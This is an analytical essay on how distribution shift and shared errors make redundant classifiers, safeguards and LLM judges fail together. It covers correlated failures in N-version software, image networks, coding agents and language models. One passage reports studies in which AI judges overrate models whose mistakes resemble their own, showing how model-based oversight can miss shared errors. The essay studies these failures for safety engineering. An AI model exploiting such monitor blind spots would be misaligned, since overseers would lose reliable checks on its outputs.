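Models with higher ID accuracy can have lower OOD accuracy on part of a shifted test set, even when the two rise together across the whole set. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method that searches for such subsets. It found them in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the shifted images.

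A trend can fall for most of the images and still rise overall. Suppose 60% of the shifted images belong to group A and 40% to group B, and a developer replaces a model that has 80% ID accuracy with one that has 90%.

| Shifted images | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (60%) | 82% | 79% |
| Group B (40%) | 60% | 80% |
| All | 73.2% | 79.4% |

The large gain on group B hides the small loss on group A. If group A were the undiagnosed patients, the upgrade would have made the safeguard worse for the patients who most needed it.

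A method that searches thousands of images for a reversal will probably find one by chance, so the existence of such a subset is weak evidence. These subsets are more convincing because some are so large and, according to Salaudeen and colleagues, the images in each have a coherent meaning. Kaplun and colleagues had already identified a set of CIFAR images on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, in work cited by Teney and colleagues.

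There is separate evidence that spurious features cause the problem, rather than testing on a subgroup in itself. Methods for estimating accuracy without labels did badly on subgroups, such as blond men, that have a strong misleading association. Yu and colleagues repeated the test on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, using each class as a subgroup. These subgroups have no strong misleading association, and the methods worked much better on them. For the agreement method, the rank correlation between estimated and true accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 across the seven classes.

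### Pretrained models and effective robustness

In the cases so far, the shift itself caused the pattern to break down. On other shifts, the accuracies of ordinary models closely follow a line, and only models trained on extra data depart from it.

Effective robustness, a model's height above the line, measures such departures. Miller and colleagues take the idea from Taori and colleagues, who studied ImageNet models in 2020. Written as a formula,

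effective robustness = OOD accuracy − Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + intercept),

where Φ converts a probit back to an accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, the line that Baek, Jiang and colleagues fitted predicts 75.7% for a network with 90% ID accuracy. A network that scored 80% would have an effective robustness of 4.3 points.

The best model for a safeguard is the one with the highest OOD accuracy, which may not be the one with the highest effective robustness. A network with 95% ID accuracy that sits on the same line has an effective robustness of zero, but it scores 83.6% on CIFAR-10.2 and so makes fewer errors than the first network.

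Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy on CIFAR-10, the satellite images and the wildlife photographs. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the pretrained networks fell further along the existing line. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line, and its position also seemed to depend on weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small.

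Miller and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the difference comes from the range of viewpoints in ImageNet. Its photographs show objects from many angles, which may help a network classify images from camera traps it has never seen. Satellite images are always taken from directly overhead, so training on other viewpoints would help little with them.

Fine-tuning still trains a network on the familiar data, and a common explanation for the drop in OOD accuracy is that the network learns patterns that work better on that data than elsewhere. Zero-shot prediction avoids this by using a pretrained model without any training for the task. The CIFAR-10 classes are a subset of the ImageNet classes, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 photographs by restricting the answers to the relevant classes. Nothing in these networks' training favoured the original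 photographs over the re-created ones in CIFAR-10.2.

The zero-shot networks formed a separate line that was closer to equal accuracy on both sets than the ordinary one, but they still scored lower on the new photographs. They should have scored the same on both sets if exposure were the whole explanation. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the familiar data, and part from the new photographs being harder for these models.

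Two versions of CLIP, the model that learned from captioned images, had no training on CIFAR-10 and scored slightly above the ordinary line but below the line for zero-shot ImageNet networks. Training only a new final layer on CLIP's features, or adding unlabelled images to the training data, generally produced smaller departures from the ordinary line than zero-shot prediction did.

Such departures are hard to interpret because a model trained on a very large and varied collection may have seen images like those in the shifted test set. It could then be above the line because the shift is smaller for it, not because it copes better with shift. Teney and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues, which found that the distribution of CLIP's training data explains its robustness and the quantity does not. Teney and colleagues infer that more data of the same kind is also unlikely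 to fix a falling line, since a larger sample would still have the source's bias.

Fine-tuning tends to remove the advantage. Teney and colleagues describe experiments by Andreassen and colleagues, who tracked pretrained models through fine-tuning. Early on, OOD accuracy rose faster than ID accuracy, and the models were above the line. By the end, they had higher ID accuracy but had returned to the line. Many safeguards are pretrained models fine-tuned for a task, so developers shouldn't assume that the original model's robustness survives. Stopping fine-tuning early might preserve some of it, but the model would probably have lower ID accuracy.

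A more recent experiment with models that take both images and text shows a similar trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests two open models, an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, after fine-tuning them on sets of images in which the share with misleading cues ranged from 0% to 100%. As that share increased, both models became more accurate on images with kinds of misleading cue that were not in the fine-tuning data, but less accurate on images without such cues. Both models are small and have since been superseded, and larger ones may not face the same trade-off.

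### Broken lines and joint failure

The line relates each classifier's accuracy on one set of data to its accuracy on another, and it can break without any change in how much the classifiers' errors overlap. Classifiers that no longer lose accuracy in step may therefore still fail on the same inputs, so a broken line does not by itself show that redundancy offers more protection.

If two tumour classifiers each have 95% ID accuracy and their errors are independent, they will fail together on one input in 400. At the new hospital, each might score anywhere from 50% to 95%. If both score 50%, independent errors would make them fail together on one input in four, a hundred times the original estimate. Their errors might not be independent, though, and the joint failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to one in two. If either classifier keeps its 95% accuracy, the two can fail together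 on at most one input in 20, but we can't tell from the ID tests whether either will.

A spurious feature can break the line and also make failures overlap. Suppose a hospital installs two copies of the design that relies on chest tubes, and their misses are unrelated among patients without a tube. Each misses 8% of cases at the training hospital, so if their misses were independent across all cases, both would miss 0.64%. But every miss falls among the 20% of patients without a tube. Each classifier misses 40% of those patients, so both miss 16% of them, or 3.2% of all cases. In the emergency department, where 90% of patients have no tube, both miss 14.4% of all cases. A hospital that chose its safeguards by ID accuracy would have preferred these two classifiers to two that look only at the lungs.

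## Do models that lose accuracy together fail on the same inputs?

In most measurements, models that lose accuracy together fail on the same inputs much more often than independent classifiers would. Accuracy figures alone can't show this, since two models with 90% accuracy each could be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 10% of inputs. To find the actual overlap, we need to measure how often the models agree or count the inputs that both get wrong.

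### What agreement adds

Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the two accuracies, *A* the agreement and *J* the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. Both are right on *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1 + *J* of the inputs. They also agree when they give the same wrong answer, which happens on a share *S* of the inputs. Adding the two kinds of agreement and rearranging gives

*J* + *S* = 1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂ + *A*.

We call the right-hand side *X*. Two models can't give the same wrong answer more often than they are both wrong, so *S* lies between 0 and *J*, and joint failure, *J*, lies between *X*/2 and *X*. If there are only two labels, two wrong answers to the same input must match, so *J* is exactly *X*/2. *J* also can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates.

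In the earlier table of wildlife photographs, models A and C each scored 80% and agreed on nine photographs out of ten. *X* is therefore 30%, and the joint failure rate must be between 15% and 20%. Counting the photographs that both models got wrong gives 20%. The next table applies the formula to two models with 90% accuracy.

| Agreement | Joint failure with two labels | Joint failure with more labels |
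|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 82% | 1% | 1% to 2% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% to 10% |
| 95% | 7.5% | 7.5% to 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

With two labels, independent errors would produce the second row. In the third row, agreement equals accuracy, so the models share at least half their errors. They fail together on at least 5% of inputs, while the multiplication rule predicts 1%. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found in 2021 that agreement roughly equals accuracy for repeated training runs of one recipe. This isn't true of most pairs of different designs, so anyone combining two designs has to measure their agreement before using the formula.

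The formula also works on shifted data, and it needs no new labels if an estimator such as ALine-D supplies the accuracies. The two networks in the earlier example were each right on 95% of familiar images and agreed on 94% of them. On shifted images they agreed on 87%, and ALine-D estimated their average accuracy at 88.6%. The formula then gives a joint failure rate between 2% and 4% on the familiar images and between 4.9% and 9.8% on the shifted ones. If their errors were independent, those rates would be 0.25% and 1.3%.

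Any error in the estimated average accuracy produces an error twice as large in *X*, because *X* includes both models' accuracies. If the estimated average is two percentage points too high, *X* comes out four points too low. Estimates based on the agreement line tend to be slightly high, so they make joint failure look rarer than it is.

Assuming that models make independent errors can make joint failures look much rarer than they are. Baek and colleagues mention an earlier method, by Jaffe and colleagues, that estimates accuracy without labels by making this assumption. Suppose two equally accurate classifiers choose between two labels and agree on 90% of inputs. If their errors were independent, each would be 94.7% accurate and both would fail on 0.28% of inputs. If their agreement rate instead equals their accuracy, each is 90% accurate and both fail on 5% of inputs, about 18 times as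 often.

### The difficulty function

The most useful theory of why separately built systems fail together comes from *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985). Eckhardt and Lee studied several programs written separately to one specification, for uses such as flight control. They imagined all the programmers who might write such a program and, for each input *x*, considered the proportion whose programs would get it wrong. They called this proportion the intensity of coincident errors, and it is now better known as the difficulty function, θ(*x*).

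The idea applies to learned classifiers if we replace the programmers with all the classifiers that a training procedure could have produced. Researchers can estimate a classifier's difficulty function by training many copies and recording what share of them gets each input wrong.

Averaging θ(*x*) over the inputs that arrive in use gives *p*, the average failure rate of a single classifier. If we pick two classifiers at random, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(*x*)². The average joint failure rate is therefore

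mean of θ² = *p*² + variance of θ.

The first term is the multiplication rule's prediction, and the second, a variance, is the error in that rule. A variance is never negative, so on average two such classifiers fail together at least as often as independent ones. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the two rates are equal only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. They consider equal difficulty unlikely in most applications.

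An example with two coins illustrates the result. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition holds half the time. Either coin alone lands tails half the time, so multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 for two tails. The true probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. The coins don't influence each other. They land tails together more often than multiplication predicts only because the same condition applies to both.

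Whether classifiers fail on the same inputs depends more on how much difficulty varies between inputs than on the average difficulty. Every classifier in the next table fails on 1% of inputs.

| Difficulty of the inputs | Two classifiers both fail | Three classifiers all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for every input | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 for 10% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 for 2% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.5% | 0.25% |
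| 1 for 1% of inputs, 0 for the rest | 1% | 1% |

Adding more classifiers of the same kind lowers joint failure only until the remaining failures are on inputs that the whole population gets wrong.

When failures are rare, even mild variation in difficulty across inputs can greatly raise the joint failure rate. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty functions, so they made up a distribution they considered reasonable. In it, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Multiplying the failure rates of two programs gives a joint failure rate of about 4 in 100 million, but the actual joint rate under this distribution, the mean of θ², is about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times higher.

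The theory describes averages over many pairs of classifiers, so a particular pair may share far fewer failures, or none. A designer who has already built two classifiers can count their joint failures on labelled data, which is a better guide to that pair than the average. The theory is more useful earlier, when the designer is judging whether to expect two separately built classifiers to fail independently.

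Eckhardt and Lee's result also depends on drawing both programs from one population. According to *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by different development methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the average joint failure rate is

mean of θ₁ × θ₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two systems then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

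Suppose a pedestrian detector with an ordinary camera misses 2% of people by day and 18% at night, while one with a thermal camera misses 18% by day and 2% at night. Half the pedestrians appear at night, and within each half everyone is equally hard to detect. Each detector misses 10% of people overall, but only 0.36% of people go undetected by both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. With two ordinary-camera detectors, 1.64% would go undetected by both.

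This advantage depends on which inputs the detectors receive. Suppose the car moves to a city where 5% of pedestrians are behind glass, and each detector misses half of them. Each detector's overall miss rate rises only from 10% to 12%, but the joint miss rate rises from 0.36% to about 1.6%, slightly higher than it would be if the detectors' misses were independent.

A distribution shift changes how often inputs of each difficulty occur, so it changes both the average difficulty and its variance. The next table compares two shifts that each raise every classifier's failure rate from 1% on familiar inputs to about 4%.

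| Data | Share of inputs with difficulty 0.5 | Difficulty of the rest | One classifier fails | Both fail | Product of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2% | 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Shifted, with more hard inputs | 8% | 0 | 4% | 2% | 0.16% |
| Shifted, with every other input slightly harder | 2% | 0.03 | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.16% |

Accuracy is almost the same under the two shifts, but the classifiers fail together more than three times as often under one as under the other. Even an exact accuracy line is therefore not enough to predict how often redundant classifiers will fail together on shifted data.

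### Overlap between image classifiers

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured overlap directly. They used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that psychologists and doctors use to compare two people's judgements, and called the result error consistency. Its starting point is the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. The statistic then removes the overlap that independent errors would produce:

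error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The overlap expected by chance is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). Error consistency is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. It equals the error correlation when two classifiers are equally accurate, and is somewhat closer to zero otherwise. Accurate classifiers can't score far below zero, because they make too few errors for those errors to coincide much less often than they would by chance. For two models with 90% accuracy, the minimum is about −0.11.

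Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard convolutional networks and one recurrent network, all trained on ImageNet, with human volunteers. They used ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered image that were absent from the networks' training: line drawings, black silhouettes, and photographs of objects given the surface texture of something else. The networks and volunteers chose among the same 16 categories, and the volunteers saw each image for a fifth of a second.

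On all three kinds of altered image, the networks' errors overlapped more than the volunteers' did. Pairs from the same family of designs generally had higher consistency than mixed pairs, but the mixed pairs' consistency was high too. The highest consistency, 0.793 on the line drawings, was between a 121-layer DenseNet and an 18-layer ResNet, which connect their layers differently. CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, had a consistency of 0.711 with an ordinary ResNet on the images with swapped textures.

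If two safeguards each failed on 10% of inputs and had an error consistency of 0.711, both would fail on 7.4% of inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because the altered images were difficult (the networks averaged 54% accuracy on the silhouettes, for example) and the overlap might be different for classifiers that rarely fail.

A person and a network made much less similar errors than two networks did. On the images with swapped textures, the average consistency was 0.068 between the ResNet and a volunteer, and 0.331 between two volunteers. A pair with a consistency of 0.068 would fail together on about 1.6% of inputs if each had a 10% error rate. On silhouettes, the more accurate networks made errors more like people's. These results are from 2020, and a person who glimpses an image for a fifth of a second may not make the same mistakes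 as one who reviews it carefully. Still, the results show that the networks' errors overlapped not only because some images are hard for everybody.

Mania and Sra's dominance probabilities also give joint failure rates for ordinary ImageNet photographs. A pair's dominance probability is how often the more accurate model is wrong while the other is right, so subtracting it from the more accurate model's error rate gives the rate at which both fail. Most ImageNet pairs had a dominance probability below 5%. At 5%, two models that are each 80% accurate would both fail on 15% of photographs, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

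### Same question or same wrong answer

Studies of language models usually measure something slightly different. They use multiple-choice tests, and many count how often two models choose the same wrong option. For a redundant safeguard, different wrong answers are no better than identical ones if the danger gets through either way. In a system that votes or compares answers, identical mistakes are worse, because they can outvote a correct answer or go undetected because the answers match. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) makes the same distinction for self-driving cars. Eckhardt and Lee counted both identical and different wrong answers as failures, cautiously assuming that nothing could take over in time even if the system noticed the disagreement.

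*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of figures on identical mistakes. It covers 349 models answering 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models answering 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong on a Hugging Face question, they chose the same wrong option 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had chosen at random. On HELM, which has fewer options per question, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

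These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they can be high even if joint failures are rare. But they can help narrow the bounds on joint failure that come from agreement. If a share *s* of joint failures have the same wrong answer, the joint failure rate is *X*/(1 + *s*). For two models with 90% accuracy and 90% agreement, the bounds are 5% and 10%, and the joint failure rate is about 6.3% if *s* is 60%, or 7% if it is 42.3%.

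Shared origins explain part of the overlap. Models chose the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture, or were similar in size. Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Both missed about 22% of all the questions.

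More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. On HELM, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%.

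In their third experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. For each pair that a person had also rated, they measured a model's error as the difference between its rating and the person's. The errors of two average models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the method, because both models are compared with the same human rating. If a person gives one résumé an odd score, both models appear to be wrong in the same direction.

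### Why overlap rises with accuracy

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend with a different measure, CAPA. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are, so CAPA compares the probabilities that two models give to every option. It calculates how often the models would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. It then subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy, and rescales the result as error consistency does.

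One study sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Using a different architecture, Mamba, did not seem to be enough to avoid it.

CAPA assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option is especially plausible, two models can score above zero just because both tend to pick it when they get a question wrong. A high score is therefore good evidence that the models pick the same wrong option when both fail, but weaker evidence that they fail on the same questions.

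Wrong official answers could also cause the trend, because a model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong. Suppose 2% of a test's official answers are wrong and two models make independent errors. If each model's real error rate is 30%, their measured error correlation is about 0.04. If the rate is 1%, the correlation is about 0.66, because most of the measured errors come from the wrong official answers. Overlap would then appear to rise with accuracy even though the models' real errors were unrelated.

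*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but six of those questions had a wrong official answer or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they can't account for most of the overlap he measured. All 37 models missed 160 questions, though they often chose different wrong options. If their errors had been independent, all 37 would have missed only about three of the same questions, even if each model had been wrong on 80% of the test.

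The median pair in Bradley's data failed together on 4,592.5 questions, or about 38% of the test. With error rates that high, a small proportion of faulty questions hardly affects the correlation. For safeguards that fail on one input in 100, the same proportion of faulty inputs could account for most of the measured overlap. Checking the labels by hand wherever all the classifiers fail would help separate shared mistakes from faulty labels.

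Better models can fail together less often even when their errors overlap more. Suppose two models have 40% error rates and an error correlation of 0.3, while two better ones have 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.6. The first pair fails together on 23% of inputs and the second on 6.4%. If the errors in each pair were independent, those rates would be 16% and 1%.

The overlap matters when one language model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges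 also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

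A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best model alone. Manrique and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, but including weak models could also pull the vote below the best one. A more informative comparison is with 15 models that have the same accuracies but independent errors, whose majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

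The numbers of questions that all 15 models got right or all got wrong are just as far from what independent errors would produce. All 15 were right on 95 questions, compared with about three if their errors were independent. All 15 were wrong on five, or 1.6%, though under independence the chance of them all missing a given question would be less than one in a billion. Three of the five are unfair because one refers to a document the models never received, one is ambiguous and one depends on a contested legal doctrine. The correct answers to the other two have the form "both" or "none of the above", which the models tended to avoid. If only those two count as real failures, the joint failure rate is still about 0.7%.

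At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a lawyer with 15 different answers has no way to tell which model is right. Redundant safeguards don't need to identify the right model, because one alarm is enough, so the share of inputs that all the classifiers miss matters more than the result of a vote.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The strongest models formed one cluster, even though they came from different companies, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't show that the strongest models share more of their errors, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two models with accuracies of 90.5% and 86.9%, for example, must both be right on at least 77% of questions.

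### Overlap before and after a shift

Ideally, researchers would measure how a shift affects joint failure by counting the inputs that the same models get wrong together, first on familiar data and then on shifted data. The language-model studies don't make this comparison, and the network figures of 0.793 and 0.711 come only from altered images.

Mania and Sra come closest to measuring joint failure. They compared which photographs in ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 each model in a trio classified correctly. They left out the photographs that all three got wrong, but their figures still allow a lower limit on joint failure. In the earlier example, two models with 80% accuracy on ImageNet fail together on 15% of the photographs, so each fails alone on 5%. The measured limits on how much each group of photographs can grow imply that this 5%, the dominance probability, rises to at most 8.5% on ImageNet-V2.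 The accuracy line that Baek and colleagues fitted predicts that each model is wrong on 31.3% of the new photographs, so the two must fail together on at least 22.8%, compared with 9.8% if their errors were independent.

So for this pair, the two models still share most of their failures after the shift, and the rate at which both fail rises by about half or more. But ImageNet-V2 is a mild shift. On CIFAR-10.1, the same calculation is not very informative for very accurate classifiers, and measuring how often they agree is more useful.

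Without a usable accuracy line, agreement can be misleading. Suppose two tumour classifiers agree on 90% of the patches from a new hospital. They are never wrong on the same patch if both are 95% accurate there, but they are wrong together on 45% of patches if both are only 50% accurate. Miller and colleagues observed a range of accuracies at the new hospital that includes both values, even among models with the same in-distribution accuracy, so the hospital would need its own labelled patches to tell the two cases apart.

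## Does building classifiers separately make their errors independent?

Building classifiers separately does not make their errors independent. In every experiment described here that tested for independence, separately built systems failed together more often than the multiplication rule predicts. A new random starting point reduces this excess only a little, while separately collected data or a different sensor seems to reduce it more. The evidence begins with experiments on ordinary software in the 1980s.

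### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Duplicating a mechanical part protects against wear, because two copies rarely wear out at the same time, but not against a design mistake, which every copy contains. N-version programming is a form of redundancy meant to protect against design mistakes in software. Several people write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report of a NASA study, how well this works depends on the degree to which design faults cause the versions to fail independently.

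*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them.

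The researchers ran the surviving versions on one million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures at these rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

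Shared teaching at one university does not explain the overlap. One version from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two versions from Irvine each failed on all 71, though independence predicts less than one shared failure for either pair. The overlap was also very uneven. Of the 90 pairs with one fallible version from each university, 54 never failed on the same input, so a designer who picked two versions at random could have chosen a pair with no shared failures.

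Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. This fault made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused joint failures on only eight inputs. Faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, caused many of the other joint failures. Comparing two systems' faults therefore can't replace counting how often they fail together.

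### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students strongly criticized the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics objected mainly that the programs were small, the students followed no prescribed development process, and 200 tests were too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only screened programs the students had already tested, and that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They also cited a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. People who write tests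 may overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

The critics also claimed a different result from their own experiment, in which six versions in six programming languages rarely contained identical faults. But this experiment counted faults, not joint failures, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that it had tested independence. The experiment's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

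Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, partly because a NASA-led group later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The group included one of their critics, although Knight's own university was also among the four. Both studies used students, which remains a weakness. Knight and Leveson also stress that their conclusion covers one small program and may not extend to others.

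Redundancy still helped in their experiment. A majority vote among three of their versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, roughly a seventeenth of the single-version rate. With independent failures, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems need.

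### Programs written by AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs. They used the original specification and made one attempt with each of 69 combinations of agent tool, model and programming language. Of these attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screen, and 27 of those 48 programs then ran on a million inputs without failing.

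At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if their errors were independent. This ratio understates the problem because one very poor version failed on 10,469 inputs, and chance overlaps with it account for about 85 of the expected 115. The excess was much larger within each programming language. At least two of the 13 Pascal versions failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about three expected, and at least two of the 17 Rust versions also failed together on 419, compared with about five expected. The number for Python was also 419, which suggests that the same inputs were responsible in all three languages.

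The usual cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the program's 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many versions instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger if the points lie almost in a line. Changing the agent tool or the language gave limited protection against such shared mistakes, as the next table shows. The table covers only pairs in which both versions failed at least once.

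| Pairs of versions | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent tool | 52 | 34 (65%) |
| Different agent tools | 158 | 87 (55%) |
| Different programming languages | 146 | 81 (55%) |

Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. Much of this improvement occurs because any two better versions can outvote the one poor version, which accounts for more than half of all single-version failures. If failures had been independent, the average failure rate for three versions would have been below one in a million.

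Results from one specification may not generalize. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) cover 224 programming-contest problems, with programs written by twelve language models in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then measured how far the shared failures of each remaining pair exceeded what would be expected by chance.

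Suppose a problem has ten tests, and one program fails three of them while another fails four. If the failures are independent, the two programs should share 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.75. If they actually share three, the score is (3 − 1.2) / 0.75, or 2.4. Independent failures would give an average score of zero.

The average score was 2.04, and the excess was statistically significant in 65.9% of pairs. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average rose to 3.39. Part of this rise came from running about twice as many edge-case tests, since the score grows with the number of tests even if the overlap stays the same. The two averages correspond roughly to error correlations of 0.7 and 0.8, so the overlap still seems somewhat greater on the harder inputs.

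Using different models reduced the overlap in failures more than using different programming languages did, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. A prompt that asked for unconventional solutions produced programs that failed on much the same tests as the others. Code from different models was clearly less similar in structure than code from one model, but its failures were still far from independent.

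Nogueira and colleagues also calculated that a majority vote among five programs delivered 44% of the benefit that independent errors would have given, or 24% if all five programs came from the same model. Yet groups from a single model were more reliable on average, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for mixed groups. Strong models probably supplied more of the single-model groups, since more of their programs survived the screening. The least correlated group would therefore not always have been the most reliable.

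### Small networks trained on separate data

Gottschalk and colleagues ran similar tests on neural networks. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. The two classifiers in a pair had either the same or different training data, architectures and initialisers (the rule for drawing a network's random starting values). They trained each of the eight combinations ten times.

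Only changing the training data clearly reduced the correlation between the two networks' errors. When the networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, the correlation fell from about 0.71 to 0.58 on EMNIST and from about 0.73 to 0.65 on CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture or the initialiser had little effect, but those changes were small. The second architecture was the first with one extra layer, and the two initialisers were close variants of one method. The experiment therefore does not show that very different designs would make the same errors.

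The networks with separate data were also less accurate. The next table compares pairs that matched in all three respects with pairs that differed in all three. The last two columns are calculated from the others, assuming that both networks in a pair were equally accurate.

| Dataset | The two networks | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
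| EMNIST | Same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| EMNIST | Different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Same | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22.3% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Different | 0.65 | 66.3% | 25.9% | 11.4% |

On this calculation, separate data gave no protection against joint failures. The letter classifiers failed together as often as before, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers did so more often, because the loss of accuracy cancelled or outweighed the benefit of lower correlation. Gottschalk and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell. They say they trained all the networks on half the data to keep the comparison fair, so smaller training sets should not be the reason.

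They also checked whether the errors were correlated only because some images were harder than others. They sorted the test images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty were the only cause and uncertainty measured it perfectly, errors within each group would have been independent, but the correlation never fell below 0.23. It was lowest for the images on which the networks were least certain. For those on which they were most certain, it was close to 1, so when the networks were confident and wrong, they were almost always wrong on the same image. Wrong labels or badly written letters could explain this. If they don't, the result is a problem for anyone who trusts a safeguard more when it is confident.

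### Training networks to disagree

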